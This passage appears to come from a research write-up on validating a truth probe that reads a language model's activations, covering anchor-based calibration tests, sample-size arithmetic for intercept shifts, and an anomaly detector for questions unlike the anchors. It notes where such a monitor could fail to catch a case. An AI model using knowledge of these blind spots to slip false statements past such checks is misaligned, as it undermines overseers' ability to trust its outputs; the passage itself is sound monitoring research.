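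5. Estimate the loading, intercept and spread on the reserved anchors and compare them with those on new easy statements. If the differences are small enough, use the scores. If the probe ranks statements well but its intercept varies, use only the ranking, and only among answers to the same question or statements of similar difficulty. Platt scaling on the other anchors may make the scores usable, but the reserved ones must confirm this.

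6. Limit use to the range that the anchors cover. Outside it, do not use the probe, even if the fitted curves look reassuring. Repeat the tests when the model changes or later events provide new labels.

A non-significant difference isn't enough to pass step 5. Suppose a laboratory can tolerate the share of false statements accepted rising from 16% to 25%. If the loading and spread don't change, the intercept can rise by up to 0.32 standard deviations. With 100 true and 100 false statements in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.20 either side of the estimate, so the estimated rise must be below 0.12. With only 20 true and 20 false anchors, the interval extends about 0.34 either side, so the probe could not pass even if the estimated rise were zero.

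For step 6, difficulty alone may not show that a question is unlike the anchors. Mallen and colleagues' anomaly detector is one possible check. It measures how far a statement's probe scores across all layers lie from the usual pattern, accounting for how the scores vary together. A laboratory could fit it to the anchors and set aside intended questions whose scores lie unusually far from the anchors' pattern. This would catch only differences that affect the scores, so it could miss a question on which human opinion is wrong for a new reason.
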